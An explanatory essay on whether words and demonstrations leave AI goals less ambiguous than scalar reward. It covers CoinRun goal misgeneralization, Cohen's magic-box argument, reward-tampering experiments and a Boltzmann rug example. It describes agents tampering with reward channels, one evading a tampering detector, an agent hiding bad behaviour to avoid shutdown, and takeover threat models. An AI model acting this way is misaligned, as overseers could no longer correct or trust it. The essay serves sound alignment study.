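# Whether instructions and demonstrations leave a goal less ambiguous than scalar reward

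## Feedback channels and the two ways a goal can stay unclear

A person can try to convey a goal to an AI system by scoring its behaviour with a number, picking the better of two attempts, doing the task while the system records, giving an instruction in words, or writing a critique of what the system did. Each of these is a *feedback channel*, a way of giving a learner information about what someone wants. A *scalar reward* is a single number for how good the behaviour or its results were. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) listed scores, preferences and demonstrations among the ways a user might convey intentions to an agent. They called the task of building agents that behave as their users intend the "agent alignment problem".

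Many people intuitively see scalar reward as the vaguest of the five feedback channels and think that words and demonstrations leave less room for error. How far this is true depends on what "unclear" means, because a goal can stay unclear in two ways.

### One room, five channels

In *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, shows a robot tidying a living room. The company says the chore is hard partly because the room changes constantly. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar household robot as a running example.

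Suppose the robot has put the books on the shelf, the toys in a basket and a half-finished jigsaw back in its box. The owner minds about the jigsaw. Here is what the owner could give the robot through each channel:

- **A score.** The owner taps 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Something was good and something was not. The jigsaw may be the reason, but so may the noise or the time it took.
- **A comparison.** The owner has seen the robot tidy on Monday and on Tuesday, and picks Tuesday. If the two attempts differed only in the jigsaw, that choice is very informative. If they differed in ten ways, it is much less so, and in neither case does the robot learn whether Tuesday was any good.
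- **A demonstration.** The owner tidies the room while the robot's cameras record. The recording shows where each thing goes, and that the jigsaw stays on the table. It also shows the owner leaving a mug on the windowsill, because the phone rang.
- **An instruction.** "Tidy up, but leave anything we're in the middle of." This covers the jigsaw, and a chess game next week, provided the robot can work out which objects the owner has in mind.
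- **A critique.** "The shelf is fine, but you shouldn't have boxed the jigsaw." The owner picks out one part of one attempt and leaves the toys unmentioned.

The last two both use words, but in different roles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates language that defines a task from language that gives feedback on behaviour, but in practice a critique often includes an instruction for next time.

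The channels also differ in what the person must be able to do. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, people find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Someone who can't fold a fitted sheet can still see that the robot has folded one badly. To demonstrate the task, though, a person has to know roughly the best way to do it. So there is good reason to use scores even if they turn out to be vague.

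### Learners and learning methods

A *learner* is a program whose behaviour changes in response to feedback. Researchers usually call it an *agent* when it acts in an environment. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action, based on what it has observed and done so far. A *trajectory* is the record of the situations and actions in one run, in order, where a run might be one complete tidying of the room.

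A *reward function* assigns numbers to behaviour. Some researchers define it over whole trajectories and others over single steps. In the second case the steps add up to a *return*, which Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, write as

R(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

where ξ is the trajectory, sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point that the robot earns at step 10 adds about 0.35 to the return.

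Four learning methods come up again and again:

- *Reinforcement learning* (RL) adjusts a policy, by trial and error, so that it earns more reward.
- *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from demonstrations to a reward function that would explain them, on the assumption that the demonstrator was doing roughly the best thing.
- *Learning from preferences* fits a reward function to people's choices between trajectories, usually so that reinforcement learning can then train a policy on it.
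- *Instruction tuning* trains a language model further on written instructions paired with good responses, so that it follows instructions it has not met before.

The examples used in instruction tuning are a kind of demonstration. How the model interprets a user's later instruction depends partly on what those examples had in common.

Current systems learn through more than one channel. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, describe the typical training stages of a frontier model: self-supervised pre-training, supervised fine-tuning (training on example outputs, including instruction tuning), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

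### The signal and what it stands for

When the owner taps 5, the room is tidy and a 5 has arrived in the robot's computer. The tap is the *feedback act*, the physical event of giving feedback. The tidy room is the *referent*, the thing the feedback is meant to be about. *Message–referent ambiguity* is uncertainty over which of these is the goal. A learner that has only seen the two together has no evidence to separate them. If it settles on the feedback act, a sensible plan is to get hold of the owner's phone and tap 5 itself.

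Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". Their central example is a box that displays a number representing how good the world is.

Now suppose the robot correctly takes the 5 as a report about the room. It still has to work out what about the room led the owner to give that score. The owner may have wanted a clear floor, everything out of sight, or everything in its usual place, and all three goals fit the score. This is *goal underdetermination*, where several goals agree with all the feedback even when the learner reads it as the person intended. More data often helps, but some kinds of data fit more than one reward function even in unlimited amounts, which theorists call partial identifiability.

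The two problems need different remedies. If the robot tidies many different rooms, it will find one where the floor is clear but the books are in the wrong place, and the owner's score will let it distinguish a clear floor from correctly placed books. More rooms won't help it distinguish "a room the owner likes" from "a 5 in the app", as long as it receives a 5 exactly when the owner likes the room.

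In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" means nothing until someone connects it to preferences. They draw on a classical result by von Neumann and Morgenstern about utilities, the numbers decision theorists use to represent how much someone prefers one outcome to another. Doubling every utility and adding 3 leaves the preferences unchanged. For example, scoring a tidy room 7 and an untidy one 2 expresses the same ranking as scoring them 17 and 7.

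### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

The standard example of goal underdetermination comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it from screen pixels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

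The reward was correct. The agent received 10 only when it reached the coin, and it did not tamper with the score. But "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward on every training level, so the rewards could not favour one goal over the other. The agent's behaviour was also ambiguous to the researchers. It could have been heading for the wall or moving right, and they needed further experiments to confirm the second reading.

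*CoinRun* (2023) suggests that the coin mattered little. An agent trained on 100,000 such levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that switched at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Coins often lie in the path of anything moving right.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The reward was the same single number throughout, so the ambiguity of a scalar reward depends heavily on the situations in which the learner receives it, not just on its being a single number.

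When feedback leaves the goal unclear, something else in the training determines it, and it's hard to predict what. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents on coloured shapes and found that the agents tended to follow shape over colour. Brown and Young also found that goals from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage that no longer rewarded them.

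CoinRun is an early result from small networks trained only on the game, and it's easy to read too much into it. Even saying that the agent preferred the right-hand end to the coin may overstate what it learned. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Better training methods also reduce the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) replaces the usual aim of high average reward with a small worst-case *regret*, the gap between what a policy earns and the most it could have earned. The paper proves that approximately meeting this aim rules out the failure, although the practical algorithms do not always meet it.

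Michael Cohen raises a different objection in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He argues that a more capable agent would keep both goals in mind, try one when they led to different actions, and correct itself according to the reward that followed. That seems right for an agent that still receives reward after training, but without that reward, the agent has no way to find out which guess was correct.

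### The case for words and demonstrations, and two doubts

A human player would need to hear only "get the coin" to understand a goal that millions of steps of reward had failed to convey. Some recent engineering work rests on this intuition. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare two robot trajectories along several axes, which they can name in their own words, and the paper describes the resulting feedback as "more granular and less ambiguous". *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that scalar reward models compress different preferences into one number, which can hide which criterion drove a judgment. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used step-by-step spoken-style commands to coach a robot through kitchen appliance tasks for which it had collected no demonstrations.

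Some goals are easy to state in words but can't be expressed by one common kind of reward function. Suppose the owner has two toys and two baskets, and doesn't mind which basket the robot uses as long as the toys end up together. The robot gets points for each toy, and the points depend only on that toy and its basket. The two acceptable arrangements (both left, both right) then have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones, because each pairing of toy and basket occurs once in each total. So the acceptable arrangements cannot both outscore the unacceptable ones, whatever points the owner chooses. The instruction "Keep the toys together" does express the goal. Abel and Ho describe a similar but more general theorem, that in any finite environment there is some division of policies into good and bad that no reward function can express if it depends only on the most recent state.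 A reward that depended on both toys at once would solve the basket case, so the limit doesn't apply to all numerical rewards.

CoinRun also shows a weakness in the intuitive case. If an expert had demonstrated the game on the original training levels, every recording would have shown a player running right to a coin at the right-hand end, so the recordings would have fitted both goals, just as the rewards did. A demonstration helps if the expert turns back for a coin, but that requires a level with a coin behind the player. The instruction "get the coin" helps only a learner that can connect the word "coin" to the object.

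The first of two doubts is that words and demonstrations are physical signals too. A sentence reaches the robot through a microphone, and a demonstration reaches it as a video file. In Hear This Idea's interview, Cohen imagines an assistant that learns from remarks like "perfect, that's great" and ends up acting to hear them. He sees the same risk in inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner might conclude that the human acted to get human-like actions recorded on its machine. He grants that a learner may find this interpretation less plausible than the corresponding one for reward. If he is right, replacing the number with a sentence may change how likely message–referent ambiguity is to cause trouble, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

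The second doubt is that words and demonstrations need interpreting. When asked why one could not just tell an agent to make the world better, Cohen asked where that text would go in the program that selects its actions. Language models now turn instructions into behaviour, but they learn to do so through training, which can itself leave goals unclear. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) states the difficulty more formally. A reward function applies to trajectories, so something must first translate a sentence into a trajectory. Demonstrations are already behaviour, but the learner still has to decide which options the person was choosing between. For example, the owner left the jigsaw on the table on purpose and the mug on the windowsill by accident, but the video shows both in the same way.

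## Reward shown as a number on a box: the message and what it refers to

The ambiguity between a message and what it refers to is easiest to see when the feedback is otherwise flawless. Michael Cohen describes such a case in the Hear This Idea interview, using a thought experiment from his 2022 paper. Suppose some designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. They point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number and then choose actions that raise it.

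The box is never wrong, so the designers don't have to worry that they are rewarding a clear floor when they meant a tidy room. An agent that tried to raise the number on the box would be trying to make the world better. Cohen worries that the agent may pursue a different number.

### Two models of the same past

Cohen describes two explanations the agent could form for its past rewards. The *distal model* equates the reward with the number the box displays, and the *proximal model* equates it with the number the camera captures. "Distal" means far and "proximal" means near, measured along the causal chain from the agent's own computation. The two numbers match as long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, so both models fit every reward the agent has received, and a longer record of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them.

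There are other possibilities besides these two. For example, the reward also equals the number that the digit-reading program sends down the wire.

Cohen takes the terms from what philosophers call the problem of distal content. When someone looks at a cup and thinks about it, the cup helped to cause the thought, but so did the light that reached the eye and the signals in the optic nerve. These causes usually occur together, so philosophers who explain what a thought is about by its causes have to say why this one is about the cup and not the light. The magic box raises the same question about reward, but here the agent can act on its answer.

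### The test with a sheet of paper

The agent can test which model predicts its reward better. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The program reads the 1 from the camera's image, and the agent receives a reward of 1. The distal model's prediction was wrong, so the agent drops that model and starts to plan around what the camera records.

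The test could hardly have come out the other way. The result of any experiment on the box has to reach the agent through the camera, so it will always agree with the camera. Cohen and colleagues put the general point in terms of what the agent concludes about its designers. It may decide that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". (The sheet of paper doesn't separate the camera from the wire behind it, but a test that did would favour the wire, which is even closer to the agent.)

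The experiment showed which physical event the reward follows, and an agent that selects actions to maximise reward needs to know nothing else. The designers obviously didn't want the agent to look at a sheet of paper, but the experiment didn't test what they wanted, so the agent didn't learn the wrong lesson. This is also why Cohen dislikes the phrase "specification gaming", the usual name for an agent exploiting a badly written reward. The specification here was perfect, and to him the phrase suggests that a more careful one would have prevented the trouble.

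### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen numbers six assumptions. The first four lead to the proximal model, and the last two make it dangerous.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so it seeks information when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not regard the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
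4. Experiments are cheap.
5. With enough actions open to it, an agent could probably gain the power to secure its reward against all interference.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen argues for the first with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to spend its early rounds of each game guessing what earns reward and testing those guesses. He grants that a system could learn one narrow task without such reasoning, but he doubts that it could learn to do general work in the world that way.

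The second and fourth assumptions depend heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose it assigns the proximal model a probability of 1 in 1,000. Honest work earns it 0.6 per step, and the paper would earn it 1 if the proximal model were right, a gain of 0.4 per step. If the agent plans a million steps ahead, the expected gain from a test is 0.001 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400 points, and a test that takes a single step loses at most one point. If it plans five steps ahead, the expected gain is 0.002 points, too little to justify the test. So an agent can think the intended reading is very likely and still find it rational to try the other. A *myopic* agent, which cares only about the next few rewards, has much less reason to run the test.

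Cohen acknowledges that none of this is inevitable. He has designed an idealised agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome among the models it still finds plausible, and calls in a human mentor when every option looks bad. He claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning, without a special effort of this kind, will probably produce agents that do experiment.

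The argument uses Assumptions 5 and 6 to get from a wrong goal to a catastrophe. An agent that maximises what its camera sees over a very long future can always do more to protect its reward. Even if its chance of losing the reward is one in a million, it can use more resources to reduce that chance to one in ten million, perhaps by building defences against comets. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and his co-author Marcus Hutter conclude that people would compete with such an agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

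That conclusion depends on far more assumptions than the ambiguity does. An agent could adopt the proximal model but lack the means to act on it. Cohen expects such an agent to avoid doing anything that looks bad, because people would switch it off if it did. If he is right, the designers could learn very little from its good behaviour about which model it held.

### Why chess is different, and why a "false reward" button doesn't help

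Cohen thinks the argument does not apply to a chess program, because the third assumption fails. "I get reward when I win" is a simple hypothesis. The proximal alternative is that a computer on some planet simulates a chess game, and reward follows whatever that computer records as a win. A program that has only dealt with pieces on a board would need much more machinery just to represent this. It also could not easily run the experiment, since its only actions are chess moves.

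This protection weakens as the agent's work gets broader. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers needs almost nothing extra to represent "what the camera sees". The household robot from the previous section is much closer to this agent than to the chess program, because it handles phones and receives its scores from one.

One of the interviewers suggests that the designers could hold up sheets of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. To do so they need some signal, such as a button that marks a reward as false. The distal model doesn't change, but the proximal model becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which again fits all the data. An agent that adopts the proximal model will try to get a 1 in front of the camera without anyone pressing the button.

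Cohen doesn't think this settles the matter. Each exception makes the proximal model a little more complicated, and learners usually have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to favour some explanations over others, often simpler ones. Enough exceptions might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it. He would like people to find out whether that could work.

### Demonstrations, praise and instructions

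The argument requires an observation that the agent treats as evidence about its goal, and a physical process that produces the observation. Very little in the argument depends on the feedback being a number.

An inverse reinforcement learner could explain its owner's tidying with a distal model, in which the owner wanted a tidy room, or a proximal model, in which the owner wanted human-like actions recorded on the robot's machine. A robot that settled on the proximal model would try to take control of the machine and make sure it kept recording such actions.

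Cohen doesn't say why a learner might find this proximal model less plausible than the one for reward. One reason might be that people tidy rooms when nothing is recording them, so a learner that knows anything about people can explain the tidying without referring to the recording. This reason is weaker when the demonstration is deliberate. An owner who tidies to teach the robot does want the recording to exist, as a means to a tidy room later, and the robot could mistake the recording for the goal.

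An agent trained on reward can test what the reward refers to by holding up the paper and seeing what number it receives, whereas one trained on demonstrations only receives more human behaviour. If the robot covered its camera and learned by some other route that the owner had carried on tidying, this would be evidence that the goal is a tidy room. But the other route would also end in the robot's machine, so the proximal reading could be extended to include it.

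Spoken praise is closer to the magic box. In Cohen's example, an assistant that acts to hear "perfect, that's great" could get the same result by interfering with its microphone. He adds that the assistant must keep hearing such remarks to continue learning what its user wants. A learner can tamper with any channel that can correct it while it works.

Instructions fit the pattern less well. "Tidy up" comes before the behaviour, and the robot doesn't succeed just by hearing it. The nearest equivalent to holding up a sheet of paper would be for the robot to influence which instruction it receives. For example, a robot that counted a day as good whenever it had done what it was told could get the owner to ask for something easy.

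Cohen asked where a sentence like "make the world better" would go in the agent's program, and he called the problem unsolved rather than impossible. This part of his case is now badly out of date, because language models can follow a huge range of instructions. The rest still applies, because the training that connects a sentence to behaviour usually relies on scores or examples, and a learner could mistake those for the goal too.

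### Does reward become a goal at all?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI researcher Alex Turner rejects the idea that an agent wonders what its reward refers to. He describes a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press changes the AI's network so that the computations that led to the press, which were about trash, become more likely in similar situations. When the AI later learns that the button exists, it can work out that pressing it would reinforce its own button-pressing, but its training has given it no interest in doing that. If it cares about trash being put away, it even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about something else.

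Turner also asks why anyone would single out reward. If the AI always worked in a blue room, the wall would be blue at every button press too, yet nobody expects the AI to pursue blue walls. He also denies that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that seek reward. Evolution selected people for the number of their descendants, he points out, but most people don't aim for that.

In the interview, Cohen replies by returning to the series of video games. An agent that has to discover the goal of each new game must treat some observation as evidence of how it is doing, and the score is the natural candidate. The agent can interfere with this observation, whatever it is and whether or not anyone calls it "reward". He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person would unless it was in some sense trying to.

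He answers that evolution is slow and selects only on lives people have actually led, so it hasn't had time to fit human behaviour to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm that contains a model of the world can check a policy against situations that have never happened.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Cohen says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. In his terms, Turner's trash collector has an enormous inductive bias towards the distal model, and the third assumption fails. Cohen objects that people take such a bias for granted instead of asking where it would come from. Turner answers that training strengthens the habits that were already producing the behaviour.

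The remaining disagreement is about how the agent learns. If the agent is still forming and testing hypotheses, a day's work in a white room will refute "the wall is blue", but nothing will ever refute "the signal arrives". If training has already fixed what the agent pursues, it has no reason to run the test. Turner limits his essay to methods that adjust a network directly after each reward, without planning through a model of the world. He concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable model of its environment, would maximise reward, though he doubts that real training leads to anything like it. Cohen's argument therefore seems strongest for an agent that keeps learning its goal from feedback while it works, and much weaker for a network that learned its habits in training and no longer learns.

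In a follow-up on TurnTrout, Turner withdraws his claim that agents can't think about reward early enough in training for it to become their main goal. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He also thinks one could easily make a language model prioritise reward by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Later experiments on reward-seeking in language models give more direct evidence.

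### Copying without a goal

A learner that only imitates predicts what a person would do in the present situation and does that. It has no goal to misread, so it needs neither the proximal nor the distal model. Cohen likes this option best. He says that no human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an egregious prediction error. He acknowledges that others in AI safety disagree.

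The drawback is that the learner also has no goal to guide it when the person makes a mistake. If the owner leaves a mug on the windowsill when the phone rings, a robot that imitates the owner will do the same. It will also struggle to do better than the people it copies.

*Quantilization* is an attempt to do slightly better than plain imitation. The agent imitates a person's better choices, for instance by choosing only among the actions the person might take that score in the top tenth for reward. Cohen points out that this can fail when the fraction is too small. An imperfect imitator can't rule out that a person would do something bizarre, so it may give each of many bizarre plans a one-in-a-million chance. An agent that picks from the top trillionth can then choose those plans, and some of them will score extremely well, so it is maximising reward again. His remedy is an imitator that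 assigns no probability to actions it isn't confident a person would take, and asks for another demonstration when it is unsure.

### Feedback about something other than the present action

The magic box is vulnerable because the agent's behaviour can change the signal used to judge it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Suppose that baking cakes also produces the maximum. In one possible world, cakes are truly worth 1 and the shower 0. In another, the shower is worth 1 and cakes 0, so the cake reading is the faulty one. The robot observes the same thing in both worlds, and any true reward it earns in one is reward it misses in the other.

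Everitt and colleagues use this mirroring to prove that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret (the true reward it misses) is at least half that of the worst policy.

They propose letting the robot learn about the shower while it is elsewhere, which they call *decoupled* reinforcement learning. They compare several richer kinds of data and judge the safest to be learning values from stories and a form of reinforcement learning with only partial supervision. Words do better than reward here because a robot can learn about the shower from a story without being in it. Demonstrations do less well in one of their examples, where a robot misreads its supervisor's actions in a certain state as a wish to stay there.

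The same method works for plain numbers. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at every step, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to score the other. Suppose the living-room robot grabs the owner's phone and adds 5 to every score. The extra points go to whichever action it asked about, such as putting a book on the shelf, so grabbing the phone gets no special credit.

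In symbols, let k be the action that the robot asks about in situation s, δ(s, k) the supervisor's honest score, and c the amount that tampering adds. The average change to the policy is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

where ∇log π(k | s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The last factor averages to zero, because an increase in the probability of one action has to come out of the others. The term with c therefore disappears, and on average the policy moves just as it would have with honest scores. The step from left to right requires that c doesn't depend on k, which is why the robot has to draw the two actions separately.

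Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks in that world, so the agent can change it by pushing a block.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
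| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, delivered without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty resembles Cohen's "false reward" button, and it failed in the way he would expect. The agent learned to nudge each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

But most of the improvement came before decoupling. The approval scores already take long-term consequences into account, so agents that learn from them look only one step ahead. Without decoupling, such an agent tampered when it came across a block on its way to the apples, but didn't go looking for one. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it.

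The paper acknowledges that the guarantee fails if an action can raise the score for questions about that same action. For example, a robot would get around the guarantee if it reprogrammed the owner's phone to give a 5 only to "grab the phone". The approval also came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, whereas a real supervisor would have to judge actions that never took place.

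Decoupling changes what training reinforces, but it doesn't give the agent any evidence about what the feedback means. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) consider designs that address the meaning directly. In one, the agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and everything the user provides as evidence about it. Under their assumptions, the agent has no reason to fake this evidence, because doing so would only leave it less well informed. Its one remaining incentive is to make the evidence more informative, which they note could go wrong if it led the agent to interrogate the user by force.

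But this agent needs a rule for how likely each piece of feedback is, given each possible intended reward. It can't learn the rule from experience, because it never observes the intended reward, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer has to specify it. The designer's rule makes the feedback refer to the tidy room rather than the number in the phone. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent needs such a rule whether the user provides scores, demonstrations or sentences.

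## A robot and a rug: one model for reading every kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues use the same rule for every kind of feedback to work out how likely it is under each possible goal. They treat feedback as a choice among several options, in which the person tends to pick one that leads to behaviour they want, and call this *reward-rational choice*. The choice is often implicit, since nobody lists the options for the person. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have left it running.

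To use the rule, a designer has to supply two things. The *choice set* is the list of options that the robot assumes the person had. The *grounding function* translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. Jeon and colleagues fill these in for each channel:

| Feedback | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
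| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Reward or punishment | +1 and −1 | +1 stands for what the robot did, −1 for what the person expected it to do |
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the instruction, each equally likely |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in its training environment when it pursues that reward function |

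The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from the choice set C is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for (the average, if c fits several trajectories), and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is the *Boltzmann* formula. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. If there are two options whose rewards differ by 1, a person with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time.

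The robot starts with a probability for each reward function, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward function would have given this feedback, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the description that assumes the least about someone who gets good results on average but not always the best. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decisions in learning from human feedback, and notes that researchers usually treat β as a fixed number. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. The choices of a careful person with weak preferences can therefore look exactly like those of a careless person with strong ones.

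### Four paths and four possible goals

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their model with a robot that has to get past a rug. A smaller version is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a rug lies between the robot and a door, and the robot has four paths:

- P1 crosses the rug with clean wheels.
- P2 goes round the rug to the door.
- P3 stays put.
- P4 crosses the rug with muddy wheels.

Three features describe each path: steps on the rug, whether the robot dirties the rug, and whether it reaches the door. P1 is (1, 0, 1), P2 is (0, 0, 1), P3 is (0, 0, 0) and P4 is (1, 1, 1). The owner has one of four goals, each of which gives every feature a weight. A path's reward is the weighted sum of its features.

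| Goal | Weights | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reach the door, keep off the rug | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: reach the door, keep the rug clean | (0, −1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: reach the door, preferably over the rug | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D: keep off the rug | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The owner actually has goal A. The robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for each goal and assumes that β = 2.

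Suppose the robot shows the owner P1 and P2, and the owner picks P2. Under goal A, P2 is worth 1 and P1 is worth 0, so the probability of this choice is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. It is also 0.88 under D, where the two paths again differ by 1. Under B the paths are equally good, which gives 0.5, and under C the owner has picked the worse one, which gives 0.12. These four numbers add up to 2.38, and dividing each by 2.38 gives the first row of the next table. The other rows come from the same calculation with different options or groundings. (Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

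| What the owner does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks P2 over P1 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Demonstrates P2, with all four paths available | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Gives P2 a +1, having expected P1 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Gives P2 a +1, having expected P3 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Says "keep off the rug", with three sentences available | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
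| Says the same, but could also have said "stay put" | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Says the same, but could also have said "go round the rug to the door" | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Says "go round the rug to the door", from those four sentences | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

After the comparison, the robot has good evidence that the owner doesn't like it on the rug. But both paths led to the door, so the robot has no evidence about whether the owner cares about the door. A and D are therefore tied.

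The demonstration breaks the tie in favor of A, because P2 is the single best path only under A. An owner with goal D could just as well have stayed put, and an owner with goal B could just as well have crossed the rug with clean wheels.

The sentence "keep off the rug" does worst. The robot assumes the owner could have said "keep off the rug" (which fits P2 and P3), "reach the door" (P1, P2 and P4) or "keep the rug clean" (P1, P2 and P3). Under goal A, "keep off the rug" is worth an average of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 and each of the others is worth 0.33, so an owner with goal A would say it only 41% of the time. An owner with goal D would say it 56% of the time. The robot ends up thinking D is the most likely goal, because a robot that never moves also keeps off the rug.

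In this room, the robot would go round the rug with any of this feedback or none. But if a sofa blocked the way round and the robot had to either cross the rug with clean wheels or stay put, the demonstration would lead it to cross, while "keep off the rug" would lead it to stay.

### A score depends on what the person expected

The two +1 rows show the same number given for the same path, but what the robot learns depends on what the owner expected. If the owner expected P1, a −1 would have meant P1, so the +1 is equivalent to choosing P2 over P1, and the robot learns exactly what it learned from the comparison. If the owner expected the robot to stay put, the robot learns that the owner wants it at the door but learns nothing about the rug. If the owner expected P2, +1 and −1 both mean P2, so the robot learns nothing.

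So a score can be as informative as a comparison if the robot knows what the owner expected, but the owner doesn't send that information with the score.

There is good evidence that people rate behavior relative to what they expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the last round, every dog took the first step of the same safe but roundabout route, and participants rated that step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among people whose dog had previously walked straight through the green squares, −18.3 among those whose dog had taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 among those whose dog had taken the best route. A robot that treated these ratings as fixed amounts of reward would have to count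 the same step as both good and bad.

### A richer vocabulary

Suppose the owner can also say "go round the rug to the door", which fits only P2, and does say it. Goal A is now the most likely at 0.36, and D drops to 0.25. Although this sentence is more precise than "keep off the rug", it leaves the robot less certain overall, because the robot's beliefs are spread more evenly over the four goals. After "keep off the rug", the robot was more confident but favoured the wrong goal.

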